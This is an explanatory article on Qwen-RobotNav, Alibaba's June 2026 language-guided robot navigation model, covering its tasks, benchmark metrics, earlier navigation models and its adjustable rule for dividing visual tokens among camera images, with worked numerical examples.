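# Qwen-RobotNav, Alibaba's robot navigation model of June 2026

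## Language-guided robot navigation and Alibaba's June 2026 release

Qwen-RobotNav is an AI model that lets a person direct a robot with a written command. Alibaba's Qwen team, which also makes the Qwen language models, released it on 16 June 2026. The model takes the command and ordinary colour images from one or more cameras on the robot, and predicts the next stretch of path the robot should follow. It works without a depth sensor or a floor plan, and can also predict paths for cars.

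A conventional indoor robot typically builds a map with a laser scanner or camera, a person marks a destination on the map, and software computes a route to it. In language-guided navigation, the person instead describes a route or something to look for, and the robot must work out from its camera images where in the building the description applies.

### From a command to a path

*Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (Zhang, Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with a robot that must enter an open space, go through the door on the right and wait just past a black doormat. The robot gets there in eight steps. At each step, it takes the command and the pictures from its current position and from earlier on the way, and outputs a short path.

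A vision-language model, a neural network that learns from images and text together and answers in text, connects the words to the pictures. Given a photograph of a hallway and asked where the doormat is, such a model can answer that it is beyond the door. Qwen-RobotNav starts from an existing vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, which already links words like "door" and "right" to camera images. The Qwen team added a small component that produces a path instead of a sentence, and trained the combined model further on navigation.

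A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software similarly cuts images into visual tokens before the model processes them. Using more tokens per image preserves more detail but requires more computation. At 256 tokens, an image may still show a sign on a door, while at 4 it shows little beyond the rough layout. The model must also divide its tokens among the images from every camera and remembered moment. If a robot has four cameras and keeps pictures from 12 moments, it has 48 images. An even split of 3,072 tokens, a middling total for this model, would give each image 64. With 24 moments, each image would get 32.

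The path consists of waypoints. Each waypoint is a position and heading for the robot to reach, given relative to the robot as three numbers: distance forward, distance sideways and the angle to face. For example, (1, 0, 0) is one metre straight ahead, with no turn. Qwen-RobotNav predicts eight waypoints at a time. In the doormat example, the first few might run straight across the open space and the later ones bend towards the door. The robot sets off along them and takes new pictures, and the model predicts eight more. The robot's own controller moves its legs or wheels.

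### The five tasks

The Qwen team trained this one model on five kinds of task, which differ mainly in what the person supplies.

In instruction following, a person describes a route in words, listing turns, doors and landmarks in order, and the robot has to follow that route to the end. The doormat command is an example. A robot that reached the doormat through a different door would not have done quite what the person asked.

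Point-goal navigation involves hardly any language. The robot receives a target's coordinates, measured from its own position, and must get there around any obstacles. In the easy cases, it can follow a nearly straight line. In the hardest cases that Zhang and colleagues generated for training, the target is 6 to 10 metres away by the walkable route, often out of sight in another room, and a robot that heads straight for it ends up facing a wall. They also count a few plain movement commands, such as "Turn left 90 degrees", as part of this task.

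When the task is to find an object, the person names or describes it but gives no route, so the robot has to search. It must keep track of which rooms it has covered, guess where the object is likely to be (a mug is more likely to be in a kitchen than in a bathroom) and change course when it guesses wrong. *阿里发布具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, gives the example of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, searching for a suitcase its owner has misplaced.

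In person following, also known as target tracking, the command describes somebody, such as a man in a blue t-shirt, and the robot has to pick him out, stay at a suitable distance and avoid bumping into anything. Other people walking in between can block its view, so the robot must recognise him when he reappears. There is no fixed destination, so a path that was right a second ago may already be out of date.

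In driving, the model produces the same output as in robot navigation, using cameras around a car to predict the path the car should take over the next moments. Depending on the set-up, it may also receive a route instruction, the car's current state or the path it has just driven. Cars move faster than indoor robots, are restricted by lanes and traffic rules, and have several other road users moving around them at once.

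Accounts of the launch differ on the number of tasks. TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Qwen robot series with three foundation models for embodied AI* (2026) lists four, apparently because its "goal-directed navigation" covers both points and objects, while 李 counts five. The number is also confusing because a larger language model that uses Qwen-RobotNav as a tool can choose among four task modes (route, point, object and tracking), which do not include driving. To get driving behaviour, the user changes the opening line of the prompt to tell the model to imagine that it is a car instead of a robot.

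### Why a partial view makes these tasks hard

When the robot with the doormat command sets off, walls may well hide both the doormat and the door from its cameras. The meaning of "on the right" depends on the direction in which the robot enters the open space; after a quarter turn, the same door is straight ahead or behind. Once the robot has gone through the door, its forward camera no longer shows the doorway, and only the earlier pictures show that it has already carried out that part of the command. Without them, it might look for another door on the right. Cameras on all sides help the robot keep track of doors it has just passed, but walls still hide the next room.

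Errors also tend to compound. If the robot takes the wrong door, the rooms that follow do not match the rest of the command, and nobody corrects it. The model has to detect the mismatch from the images, or it will apply the rest of the command to the wrong place and may, for example, stop at the wrong doormat.

The model can't keep every picture in full detail, because it can process only so many tokens. The number of images is the number of cameras multiplied by the number of moments, so it keeps rising as long as the robot walks. Some images must be dropped or reduced in detail, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the task. Following a route can require a landmark from dozens of steps back. Following a person requires the last few pictures, and older ones are mostly noise because the person has moved. In an object search, the robot needs a broad record of where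 it has been while it explores, then a sharp picture of what is in front of it once the object is in view. Earlier models applied one fixed rule to all these tasks. The main idea of Qwen-RobotNav is to make the rule a setting that a person or another program can change with each call.

The setting can help when the software has to shrink the pictures to save tokens, because the network can't recover a door sign that disappeared in the shrinking. When there are enough tokens to avoid shrinking, the setting seems unnecessary, since the network could learn from the command which pictures to attend to. How much the adjustable rule improves on a sensible fixed one would have to be tested.

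### How tests score a run

Researchers mostly compare navigation models in simulators built from scans of real buildings. For following written directions, the usual benchmark is VLN-CE, in which the simulated robot moves freely through the rooms and must decide when it has arrived. Five measures are common.

The success rate (SR) is the share of runs that meet the benchmark's success condition, which in route following means stopping within 3 metres of the goal. A robot that stops on the wrong side of a door can still count as successful if it is close enough to the goal, so a high success rate does not mean that the robot followed every detail of the command.

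Oracle success (OS or OSR in tables) is a looser measure that counts every run in which the robot came within 3 metres of the goal at any moment, wherever it finally stopped. The name refers to an imagined oracle that calls out "stop" at the best point. A robot that passes the doormat and continues down the corridor scores an oracle success but an ordinary failure. The gap between the two rates shows how often the robot reaches the goal but doesn't stop there.

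Navigation error (NE) is the distance in metres between the stopping point and the goal, averaged over all runs. A few bad runs can raise it sharply. If nine runs end 1 metre from the goal and the tenth ends 31 metres away, the average error is 4 metres, even though nine of the ten runs succeeded.

SPL stands for success weighted by path length. It takes efficiency into account: a success counts for less the longer the route taken was than the shortest one. For a single run the score is

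S × L / max(P, L)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L is the length of the shortest path to the goal and P is the length of the path the robot took. Say the shortest path is 10 metres and the robot walks 12.5 metres before stopping in the right place. The run counts 10 / 12.5 = 0.8. If a second robot covers exactly 10 metres but stops too far from the goal, its run counts 0. Over these two runs the success rate is 50% and SPL is 0.4, or 40% as most tables print it. The "max" in the formula deals with a quirk of the 3-metre rule. A robot may stop 2 metres short, succeed, and so walk less than the full shortest path; without the "max" it would earn more than 1.

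SPL is harder to interpret for object search because it compares the robot's path with the shortest path to the object, and the robot does not know where the object is. If a mug is 10 metres away and the robot sensibly checks two other rooms first, walking 40 metres in all, the run scores 0.25. A low SPL in object search can therefore reflect a thorough search as well as a clumsy one, and the scores are not comparable with those for route following, where the command gives the route.

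None of these four measures checks whether the robot took the route that the person described. The fifth, nDTW (normalised dynamic time warping), does. It pairs the points of the robot's path with the points of the reference route, in order, and adds up the distances between the pairs. Matching in order matters: a robot that visits the right places in the wrong sequence gets a poor score. The sum, D, then becomes a score between 0 and 1:

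nDTW = exp(−D / (n × 3 m))

Here n is the number of points on the reference route, and 3 m is the same success distance as before. A perfect match gives 1. If D is 1 metre per reference point, the score is about 0.72, and at 3 metres per point it is about 0.37. This measure would give a lower score to the robot that reached the doormat through the wrong door. For longer and more detailed commands, it arguably comes closest to measuring whether the robot did what the person wanted. Unfortunately, many published results leave it out.

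Person following and driving need their own metrics, because a moving target has no fixed shortest path and a driving score must account for collisions as well as arrival.

### The release

Alibaba launched Qwen-RobotNav as one of three models in its Qwen-Robot Suite. Chen (2026), in *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models*, an article in the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*, reports that the suite was the company's first set of models for robots and that its research unit Tongyi Lab developed it. The second model, Qwen-RobotManip, controls robot arms and hands, and the Qwen team trained it on more than 38,000 hours of openly available data. The third, Qwen-RobotWorld, generates video of how a scene is likely to unfold, which developers can use as training material or to preview a robot's movements.

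Chen describes the three as interconnected layers, with navigation and the video model working in tandem. That may be the plan, but Zhang and colleagues report no experiments connecting Qwen-RobotNav to either of the other two. They tested it instead with a general-purpose Qwen language model that splits long tasks into steps.

Alibaba said that selected Alibaba Cloud customers in the robotics sector had already begun pilot tests by the launch. The announcement, which the business site Mid-East.Info published as *Entering the Physical AI Era*, did not name the customers or give any results, so the pilots are evidence of little beyond commercial interest.

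The technical report is much more detailed. It covers the design, training data and test results, mainly for the versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). A 2-billion-parameter version also appears in the comparison of sizes. Jiazhao Zhang, one of the three project leads, was also first author of NavFoM, an earlier navigation model that is a main point of comparison in the report.

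Neither the technical report nor the launch announcement specifies a licence, or which sizes of the model, if any, people outside Alibaba could download. The report's title page lists a GitHub repository under Qwen's account, but a repository can hold anything from a short description to a complete working system. News coverage describes the model as "released", which could mean released only to pilot customers. The phrase "open-source" in that coverage refers to the data behind Qwen-RobotManip.

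In September 2026 the Qwen team published Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B, an open-source model that both interprets driving scenes and plans the vehicle's movements, as reported in TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen releases open-source model for autonomous driving* (2026). This release could add to the confusion, but it is a separate model, and its openness doesn't show that Qwen-RobotNav is open too. There is no firm basis for calling Qwen-RobotNav an open-weight model, either at its launch in June or as of December 2026. Anyone who wants to run it should first check the repository for the trained weights and a licence that covers the intended use.

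## Earlier navigation models and what they remembered of the route

Each system that the Qwen team compares with Qwen-RobotNav needs a rule for which past images to keep. The rule determines which earlier views the model can use and how long each prediction takes.

### From a running summary to a video

Jacob Krantz and colleagues introduced the VLN-CE benchmark in 2020 and tested two recurrent networks on it, Seq2Seq and CMA. Both networks summarize what they have processed so far in a fixed-length list of numbers, which they update with the new image at each step, and they keep no past images. Seq2Seq combines this list with an encoding of the whole command to choose the next movement. CMA, short for cross-modal attention, also picks out the words and the parts of the image that matter most at that moment.

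The list never grows, so step 100 takes no longer than step 1. But the network has to select at step 5 what to keep for step 50. If the list does not record which door the robot came through, the network has no earlier picture to check. *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the paper on NavFoM, lists success rates on R2R of 25% for Seq2Seq and 32% for CMA, both with a depth sensor. With colour images alone, the rates were 0% and 5%.

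NaVid (2024) treated the robot's run as a video. It fed the frames to a language model as visual tokens alongside the command, so the model could relate any word to any earlier frame. It used one colour camera and no depth sensor, and reached 41.9% on R2R. But every step added tokens, which slowed the model down. *Uni-NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts the delay at typically one to two seconds per prediction. In that time, a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel up to a metre, unless it stopped to wait.

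Their own model, Uni-NaVid, keeps old frames but stores them in less detail. It starts with 256 tokens per image and averages neighbouring ones until the current frame has 64, each of the previous 64 frames has 4, and every older frame has 1. If an old frame's token is nearly identical to the one before it (a cosine similarity above 0.95), the software merges the two, so a long walk down a plain corridor can shrink to a few tokens. After 200 steps the uncompressed video would come to 51,200 tokens, while Uni-NaVid keeps at most 64 + 256 + 135 = 455. A prediction takes about 0.2 seconds and covers the next four movements, each a 25-centimetre step, a 30-degree turn or a stop.

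One token can probably convey that the robot was in a kitchen, but not the words on the kitchen door's sign. Uni-NaVid's design assumes that the robot needs detail only about what it saw recently.

### Fast and slow parts

StreamVLN (2025) has a fast memory and a slow one. The fast memory keeps the latest images and movements in full, and the model reuses the calculations it has already made on them, so a new image adds little work. The slow memory holds a thinned-out record of what came earlier. The software works out where in the building each piece of an image lies, and when several pieces show the same spot, it keeps only the newest.

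InternVLA-N1 and DualVLN, also from 2025, divide the work as well as the memory. A large vision-language model, the slow planner, reads the command and the images and sets an intermediate target. A smaller network, the fast controller, steers towards that target and updates the path many times before the planner sets another. *ABot-N1* (2026), which describes a later model with the same division, gives the usual reason for it, that a single network has to reason about the command and control the motion at the same rate, although reasoning is slow and control is fast. The division also eases the memory problem, because the planner needs the record of the route to judge how much of the command the robot has carried out, while the controller can mostly work from the current view.

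It is hard to tell how much separating the planner from the controller helps. *ABot-N0* (2026) lists InternVLA-N1's success rate on RxR as 49.5% with the planner alone and 53.5% with the planner and controller together. But the combined version also uses a depth sensor, which may account for some of the four-point gain.

OmniNav (2025) applies a fast-and-slow design to exploration too. Its fast module works from a short visual history and the current subtask, while its slow module uses a longer record and the frontiers, where explored space borders unexplored space, to choose where the robot should go next. Among the earlier panoramic systems in *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, OmniNav scores best on every VLN-CE measure reported for it, and its 69.5% success on R2R equals that of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-RobotNav.

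### NavFoM and the forgetting curve

NavFoM (2025), short for navigation foundation model, is the closest predecessor. It accepts images from different numbers of cameras and predicts eight waypoints for wheeled and legged robots, drones and cars. Its language model is Qwen2-7B, an older Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues trained NavFoM on 8.02 million navigation samples and 4.76 million questions about images and videos.

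The memory works within a fixed total of tokens. The newest image from each camera gets 64 tokens and every older image gets 4. Each image also carries one extra token that marks its time and camera angle, which brings the cost to 65 for a new image and 5 for an old one. With a budget of B tokens and N cameras, the number of past moments that fit is therefore about

(B − 65N) / (5N)

At 2,048 tokens, this gives 396 moments for one camera, 89 for four and 55 for six. A typical run on RxR takes about 122 steps, so a one-camera robot can keep every moment, a four-camera robot has to drop about a quarter of them, and a six-camera robot has to drop more than half.

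To decide which ones to drop, NavFoM gives each past moment a probability of staying:

P(t) = (1 − ε) × e^(k(t − T)/T) + ε

T is the current step and t is the step at which the robot took the pictures. The floor ε is 0.1, so even the oldest moment has at least one chance in ten of being kept. The software calculates k, the steepness of the curve, so that the expected number of tokens for a run of that length fits the budget. Zhang and colleagues took the shape from the "forgetting curve", the psychological finding that people lose memories quickly at first and then more slowly.

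For the four-camera robot at step 122, k is about 0.75. The oldest moment has a 53% chance of being kept, one from halfway through the run has a 72% chance, and the newest is always kept. By step 400 the curve must be much steeper, and a moment from halfway has only a 12% chance, barely more than the oldest. The method fails on very long runs because the 10% floor alone exceeds the budget. Zhang and colleagues give the example of 1,120 steps with four cameras, which is far longer than the usual benchmark runs.

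They also compared the forgetting curve with other rules on RxR, using four cameras. At 2,048 tokens, NavFoM succeeded on 64.4% of runs with the curve, 63.2% with Uni-NaVid's merging and 62.4% with evenly spaced frames. The choice of rule seems to matter most when tokens are scarce. At 1,024 tokens, the success rate was 62.5% with the curve and 59.7% with even spacing. The effect on nDTW, the route-matching score, was larger. Halving the budget lowered it from 63.9 to 57.9 with even spacing, but only from 65.8 to 64.1 with the curve.

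These results do not fit the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, which states that NavFoM "uniformly sub-samples frames" and puts NaVid and Uni-NaVid in the same category. Uni-NaVid uses three levels of detail, and NavFoM uses a curve that its designers proposed as an improvement on uniform sampling. Their example of a uniform sampler is NaVILA, a 2025 model for legged robots. The mistake is odd because Jiazhao Zhang is first author of the papers on NaVid, Uni-NaVid, NavFoM and Qwen-RobotNav, and Gengze Zhou, another of Qwen-RobotNav's project leads, also worked on NavFoM.

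The criticism does hold in a narrower form, because the token budget and the length of the run determine NavFoM's curve. An operator can raise the budget but can't change the balance between old and recent images within it.

NavFoM's handling of cameras has a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues ran it on RxR with one to six cameras and the same 2,048 tokens. Results improved up to four cameras but slipped slightly at six. They explained that six cameras show little that four do not, while the additional images push out history that the model needs to match against the command. They suggested allocating tokens according to each camera's usefulness but left that for later work. Qwen-RobotNav does roughly this with its adjustable camera weights.

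### ABot-N0 and its history buffer

ABot-N0 is an earlier Alibaba model from AMAP CV Lab, the computer-vision group of the company's mapping unit. It handles five tasks: following a route, reaching a specified point, searching for an object, following a person, and finding the entrance of a named place such as a shop. It does not drive cars. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model processes the command and the camera images. In the panoramic setting, the cameras face left, forward and right, with none at the back.

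A separate component turns the language model's output into five waypoints by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a path. This helps when there are two good paths. If half the training examples pass a chair on the left and half on the right, flow matching can produce a path on one side, while a network trained to minimise the average squared error, as NavFoM is, may predict a path between the two, into the chair.

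The Qwen team describes ABot-N0's memory as a sliding window, in which the model keeps the latest few images and loses everything older. *ABot-N0* describes it more loosely as an explicit "visual history buffer" to which the software adds "relevant historical frames", which leaves open how the software judges relevance. The difference matters for a long command. With a strict window of ten moments, the robot in the doormat example would lose its last view of the door ten steps after passing it. A buffer that selected frames by relevance could keep that view.

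Two other parts of the design reduce how much the model has to remember. AMAP used other AI models to split 30,000 recorded routes into smaller instructions, each marked with the point where the robot completes it. The resulting 1.3 million training samples pair current and past images with the parts of the command already done and still to do. A model that has learned to judge its progress this way may need fewer past images. ABot-N0 also runs inside a larger system that includes a planner and stores, outside the model, a short-term record of the current mission and a long-term map of places and the connections between them.

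### Qwen-VLA, the Qwen team's earlier model

In May 2026, a month before Qwen-RobotNav, the Qwen team published *Qwen-VLA*, which describes a single vision-language-action (VLA) model for both manipulation and navigation. The model combines Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model, with a flow-matching component of about 1.15 billion parameters that produces the movements.

Navigation and arm control are hard to combine because they need different outputs. Each navigation step has three values, which give the change in position and heading, while an arm with a gripper or a hand needs more. Qwen-VLA uses one table of numbers for all tasks, fills the columns a task does not need with zeros, and excludes those columns from the training error. A sentence at the start of the prompt specifies the robot and how to control it.

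Its handling of past observations is much less developed than NavFoM's. The input can be one image, several images, a video or a "history window", and the Qwen team mentions episodic memory, a lasting record of the run, as a possible extension. The Instruct version succeeded on 57.5% of R2R runs and 59.6% of RxR runs. Its oracle success on R2R was 69.0%, so in more than a tenth of runs the robot reached the goal but did not stop there.

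Qwen-RobotNav reached 73.4% on RxR with a single camera. The specialised model navigates better, but the comparison doesn't show whether its better memory is the reason, because the two models also differ in their underlying vision-language model, their training data and the range of tasks they had to learn.

### Can one memory rule suit every task?

The Qwen team begins its case against fixed rules by observing that navigation tasks differ in how much of the past they need. An experiment on Uni-NaVid provides good evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues trained the model three times, with a different amount of memory each time, and tested each version on four tasks. The figures are success rates in per cent, except for question answering, where they are the percentage of correct answers. In that task, the robot walks to the relevant place and answers a question about it.

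| Images available to the model | Route following (RxR) | Object search | Question answering | Person following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 9.6 | 44.3 | 32.5 | 56.3 |
| Current frame and previous 64 | 39.7 | 67.8 | 44.1 | 59.7 |
| All frames, older ones coarser | 48.7 | 73.7 | 47.3 | 61.2 |

Without memory, route following nearly collapses, while person following loses about five points. This is the contrast on which the Qwen team relies.

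Its conclusion that no single rule can serve all the tasks has less support in these figures, because the version with the most memory did best on all four. That includes person following, where old images are supposed to be mostly noise. The old images did no visible harm there, and may have held a little useful information, such as how the person looked before somebody else blocked the view.

A defender of the diagnosis could answer that Uni-NaVid's old frames used very few tokens. The current frame had 64 tokens in every version of the experiment, so old frames never took tokens from it. They do when several cameras share a tight token budget, and NavFoM's slight decline at six cameras is a sign of that. This argument supports only the narrower claim that a fixed rule causes trouble when tokens are short.

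Route following and person following are less opposed in measured results than the diagnosis suggests. NavFoM followed routes better when its memory favoured recent images than when it spread them evenly, and a fairly strong preference for recent images also helped in the Qwen team's trials on R2R. Both tasks seem to do well with a detailed record of the present and a coarser one of the past, though they differ in how much of the past they need.

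ABot-N0 succeeded more often than NavFoM on the long routes of RxR, by 69.3% to 64.4%, although the Qwen team says it keeps only a sliding window, which should make long routes harder. It also completes more person-following runs than Qwen-RobotNav, although Qwen-RobotNav keeps the person in view for more of the time. These results show that a model with a fixed memory rule can be competitive on both tasks, but they don't establish which kind of memory is best, because ABot-N0 also had different training data and a different way of producing paths.

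Object search is the best argument for a memory rule that can change during a run, because the robot's needs change once the object comes into view. In Uni-NaVid's tests, searching without memory was 29 points worse. Each version of the model used the same rule from start to finish, so the results don't show whether old images stop being useful once the object is in view.

Developers have continued to use fixed rules since Qwen-RobotNav. *LightNav-0* (2026), published two months later, describes a general navigation model that again follows a forgetting curve, sampling older frames less often and storing them more coarsely.

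## How Qwen-RobotNav turns camera images into a path

Suppose the robot with the doormat command has four cameras, facing front, right, back and left, and has taken pictures at four moments since it set off. It now has 16 pictures and needs its next path. Ordinary software first picks which moments to use, calculates how many visual tokens each picture may take up, and shrinks the pictures to fit. A vision encoder, the part of the neural network that processes images, converts them into tokens. The software adds the command and short text labels. A language model processes the whole sequence, and a small network converts the result into eight waypoints.

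The software that runs before the neural network applies the memory rule, so changing the rule's settings between calls doesn't change the network.

### What Qwen3-VL contributes

Nearly all of the neural network comes from Qwen3-VL, which the Qwen team released in September 2025. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, all under the open Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can obtain the model that Qwen-RobotNav started from.

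The vision encoder cuts a picture into small square patches and produces a list of numbers for each. Layer by layer, it mixes in information from the other patches, so the numbers for a patch of black rubber can reflect that it is part of a doormat in front of a door. A component called the merger then combines each 2 × 2 block of patches into one visual token, in the format the language model takes as input.

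Many image encoders accept only one picture size. The Qwen team continued training this one, a SigLIP-2 design, on pictures of varying size, and its position information adjusts to each picture's size. Qwen-RobotNav needs this ability because its memory rule gives almost every picture a different size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), which compares several families of vision-language models, notes that recent Qwen models add tokens in small steps as the picture grows. The InternVL models add tokens a whole tile at a time, which would make fine adjustments much harder.

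The 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL have an encoder of about 300 million parameters, and the larger versions have one of about 400 million. So the 8-billion version of Qwen-RobotNav presumably has both a larger encoder and a larger language model than the 4-billion version, and either could explain a difference in their scores.

Qwen3-VL also has shortcuts between the encoder and the language model, called DeepStack. Without them, the language model would receive only the encoder's final output, which describes objects well but may have lost edges and textures. DeepStack takes features from three earlier levels of the encoder, passes each through its own merger, and adds the results to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model. *ReLoop-UME* (2026), a paper on reusing the layers of such models, gives different locations for these additions in the 2-billion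 version: layers 5, 11 and 17 of the language model. Those numbers more likely refer to levels of the encoder, which has 24 layers in that version, because the Qwen team explicitly describes the additions as going into the language model's first three layers.

*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the shortcuts in Qwen's version of DeepStack keep the same grid and number of visual tokens throughout. In the original DeepStack, the additional inputs were enlarged crops of the picture, which added detail. If the software has shrunk a picture to 22 tokens, Qwen's version can pass on more of what remains, but it can't restore what the shrinking removed.

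According to the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, the features that DeepStack preserves are critical for spatial reasoning, but the Qwen team did not test the navigation model without DeepStack. The available evidence comes from a different internal model, where DeepStack raised the average score over 11 image benchmarks from 74.7 to 76.0. The gain was 2.3 points on questions about infographics but only 0.4 on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs. A robot's camera images are more like everyday photographs than infographics, so DeepStack may matter less for navigation than for reading documents.

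The language model is a Qwen3 model that represents each text or image token as a list of numbers. Each layer can update a token's list using information from the tokens before it. The 2-billion-parameter version has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each list.

Qwen3-VL can process 262,144 tokens at once, so the Qwen team seems to overstate the case for a small token budget when it writes that the pictures would rapidly exceed what any language model can take in. Four pictures at 256 tokens each come to 1,024 tokens per moment, so Qwen3-VL could take in about 256 moments, roughly twice the length of a typical run on RxR. Qwen-RobotNav's usual budgets of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens are less than 2% of that limit. Speed is a better reason for a small budget, because the model has to process all the tokens before it can produce a path, and a moving robot can't wait long for one.

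### Choosing moments and weighting pictures

The software first chooses which moments to keep, using one of two modes. "Latest" keeps the most recent ones, while "Random" samples from the whole run, so some early pictures are kept. Random sampling presumably always includes the current moment, since the robot could hardly steer without it, but the description is not explicit about this.

This choice is cruder than the steps that follow. Once the robot has walked far enough, "latest" drops the images of the door it came through, and no other setting can bring them back. This mode uses the same kind of sliding window that the Qwen team criticises in ABot-N0, except that the caller can switch it off. "Random" can also drop those images by chance.

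Each moment that remains gets a weight:

ω(t) = e^(γt / (T′ − 1))

T′ is the number of moments kept, and t numbers them from 0 for the oldest to T′ − 1 for the newest. The oldest moment always has weight 1 and the newest has weight e^γ. If there is only one moment, its weight is 1. The temporal decay γ therefore sets how steeply the weights rise towards the present:

| γ | Newest moment's weight, relative to the oldest | Share of all weight in the newer half of a long history |
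|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 62% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 73% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 82% |

The formula uses a moment's place in the queue, not its age in seconds or steps. With "random" sampling, the weights of two neighbouring moments differ by the same factor whether they are one step apart or fifty. For a given γ, the weights also fall off more slowly from one moment to the next when the history contains more moments. At γ = 2, each moment weighs 1.95 times as much as the one before it if there are four, but only 1.11 times as much if there are 20.

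The software multiplies the time weight by a camera weight. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* gives example camera weights of 2 for the front camera, 1 for each side camera and 0.5 for the rear camera. The front camera gets the most weight because it shows the obstacles, the free floor and usually the goal, while the rear camera mostly repeats what the robot has already passed. Only the ratios matter, so doubling all four weights changes nothing, and a robot with one camera doesn't need camera weights.

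Each picture has a minimum and a maximum number of tokens, because dividing the budget strictly in proportion to these weights would leave some old pictures with almost none and give the newest front picture more than are useful. The software first gives every picture the minimum, then divides the remaining tokens in proportion to the weights. It cuts any picture above the maximum back to the maximum and shares the surplus among the other pictures by weight, repeating this step until no picture exceeds the maximum.

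### A worked example

This example uses the doormat robot's 16 pictures, the camera weights above, γ = 2, a budget of 2,048 tokens, a floor of 4 and a ceiling of 256. There are only four moments, so we assume the software keeps them all.

The time weights are 1, 1.95, 3.79 and 7.39, which add up to 14.13. The camera weights add up to 4.5, so the total weight of all 16 pictures is 14.13 × 4.5 = 63.6. The floor of 4 tokens per picture uses 16 × 4 = 64 tokens and leaves 1,984, or 31.2 per unit of weight.

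The newest front picture has a weight of 7.39 × 2 = 14.78, so its share would be 4 + 14.78 × 31.2, or about 465 tokens. The ceiling cuts this to 256 and frees 209 tokens for the other pictures. Three of those are already close to the ceiling, with 241 tokens for the previous front picture and about 235 each for the newest right and left pictures. Their shares of the 209 tokens raise them to 273, 266 and 266, so the software cuts them to 256 as well. This frees another 38 tokens for the remaining 12 pictures, none of which then exceeds the ceiling.

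The oldest rear picture, which has the lowest weight, started with a share of just under 20 tokens and ends with 22. The full result, in rounded numbers, is:

| Moment | Front | Right | Back | Left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 78 | 41 | 22 | 41 | 182 |
| Second | 148 | 76 | 40 | 76 | 340 |
| Third | 256 | 144 | 74 | 144 | 618 |
| Newest | 256 | 256 | 140 | 256 | 908 |

The ceiling makes the division more even than γ alone would. The newest front picture gets 3.3 times as many tokens as the oldest one, instead of 7.4 times. The ceiling also reduces the effect of the camera weights. At the newest moment, the front camera gets no more tokens than the side cameras, although its weight is twice theirs.

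The settings have no effect when there are few pictures. A run starts with four pictures, which can hold at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tokens, so the software lowers the budget to 1,024 and every picture gets 256. At the second moment there are eight pictures, which use exactly 2,048 tokens at the ceiling. The weights begin to matter only at the third moment, or at the ninth for a robot with one camera. If the caller raised the budget to 4,096 in the worked example, all 16 pictures would reach the ceiling and changing γ would not affect the result.

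Long histories cause the opposite problem. Keeping the same settings and increasing only the number of moments reduces the newest front picture as follows:

| Moments kept | Tokens for the newest front picture |
|---|---|
| 4 | 256 |
| 8 | 240 |
| 16 | 117 |
| 32 | 53 |
| 100 | 9 |

With 100 moments, the floor alone takes 1,600 of the 2,048 tokens. Raising γ to 3 gives the newest front picture only 10 tokens instead of 9. NavFoM avoids this shortage by reserving 64 tokens for the newest picture from each camera. Qwen-RobotNav reserves only the floor, so during a long run the number of moments kept probably matters more than γ. The description of the algorithm doesn't specify that number, so the exact balance between past and present in the Qwen team's own runs is hard to reproduce.

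To save tokens, NavFoM drops some past moments and stores the remaining old pictures at the same low level of detail. Qwen-RobotNav can keep a moment for longer while gradually shrinking its pictures. This makes a landmark less likely to disappear all at once, but it may become too small to recognise.

The Qwen team calls the allocation "an empirically proven heuristic" and expects that a more principled algorithm could improve on it. "Heuristic" seems right, because the calculation uses only a picture's age and camera, not its content or the command. A blank wall ahead therefore gets 256 tokens, while an old rear view of the door mentioned in the command gets 22. Some earlier systems, such as Uni-NaVid, did take content into account. "Task-adaptive" means that the caller can choose different settings for different tasks, not that the formula adapts by itself.

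"Empirically proven" is harder to support, because the team varied B and γ but didn't compare this formula with another allocation rule on the same model. The experiments can show that the method works and which settings suit it, but not whether NavFoM's curve would have done as well with Qwen3-VL.

### From tokens to pixels

To convert a token count into a picture size, the software needs to know how much of a picture one token covers. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes the merging of 2 × 2 patches but does not state the size of a patch. Hugging Face's *Qwen3-VL*, the documentation for a widely used software library that runs the model, gives 16 pixels as the default, and *ReLoop-UME* lists the same figure for the 2-billion version. One token therefore covers 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all. (Qwen2-VL had patches of 14 pixels, so calculations for that model don't carry over.)

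The newest front picture, with 256 tokens, gets 262,144 pixels, which is 512 × 512 if it is square. The oldest rear picture, with 22 tokens, gets 22,528 pixels, or about 150 × 150. A picture with the minimum of 4 tokens is 64 × 64 pixels.

The software keeps each picture's proportions but rounds both sides to multiples of 32 pixels, so the actual token counts differ slightly from the allowances. A 4:3 picture with an allowance of 256 tokens would measure about 591 × 443 pixels before rounding. Rounding to the nearest multiples gives 576 × 448, which is 18 × 14 = 252 tokens. The rear picture is rounded to 160 × 128 pixels, which is 20 tokens.

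The doormat's size in the picture depends on the lens. If the camera's view is 90 degrees wide, a doormat 60 centimetres wide and 3 metres away would be about 51 pixels wide in the 512-pixel picture and 15 in the 150-pixel one. A dark shape 15 pixels wide may be enough for a model to infer that it is a doormat, if one is likely to be there. Lettering is harder to recognise. On a sign 2 metres away, letters 10 centimetres high would be about 13 pixels high in the large picture and 4 in the small one, too few to read.

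Qwen-RobotNav shrinks images before encoding them, whereas Uni-NaVid encodes a frame in detail and then averages its tokens. Shrinking first reduces computation in both the encoder and the language model. But an image's assigned size usually changes as new images arrive, so the encoder has to process it again. StreamVLN avoids re-encoding recent images.

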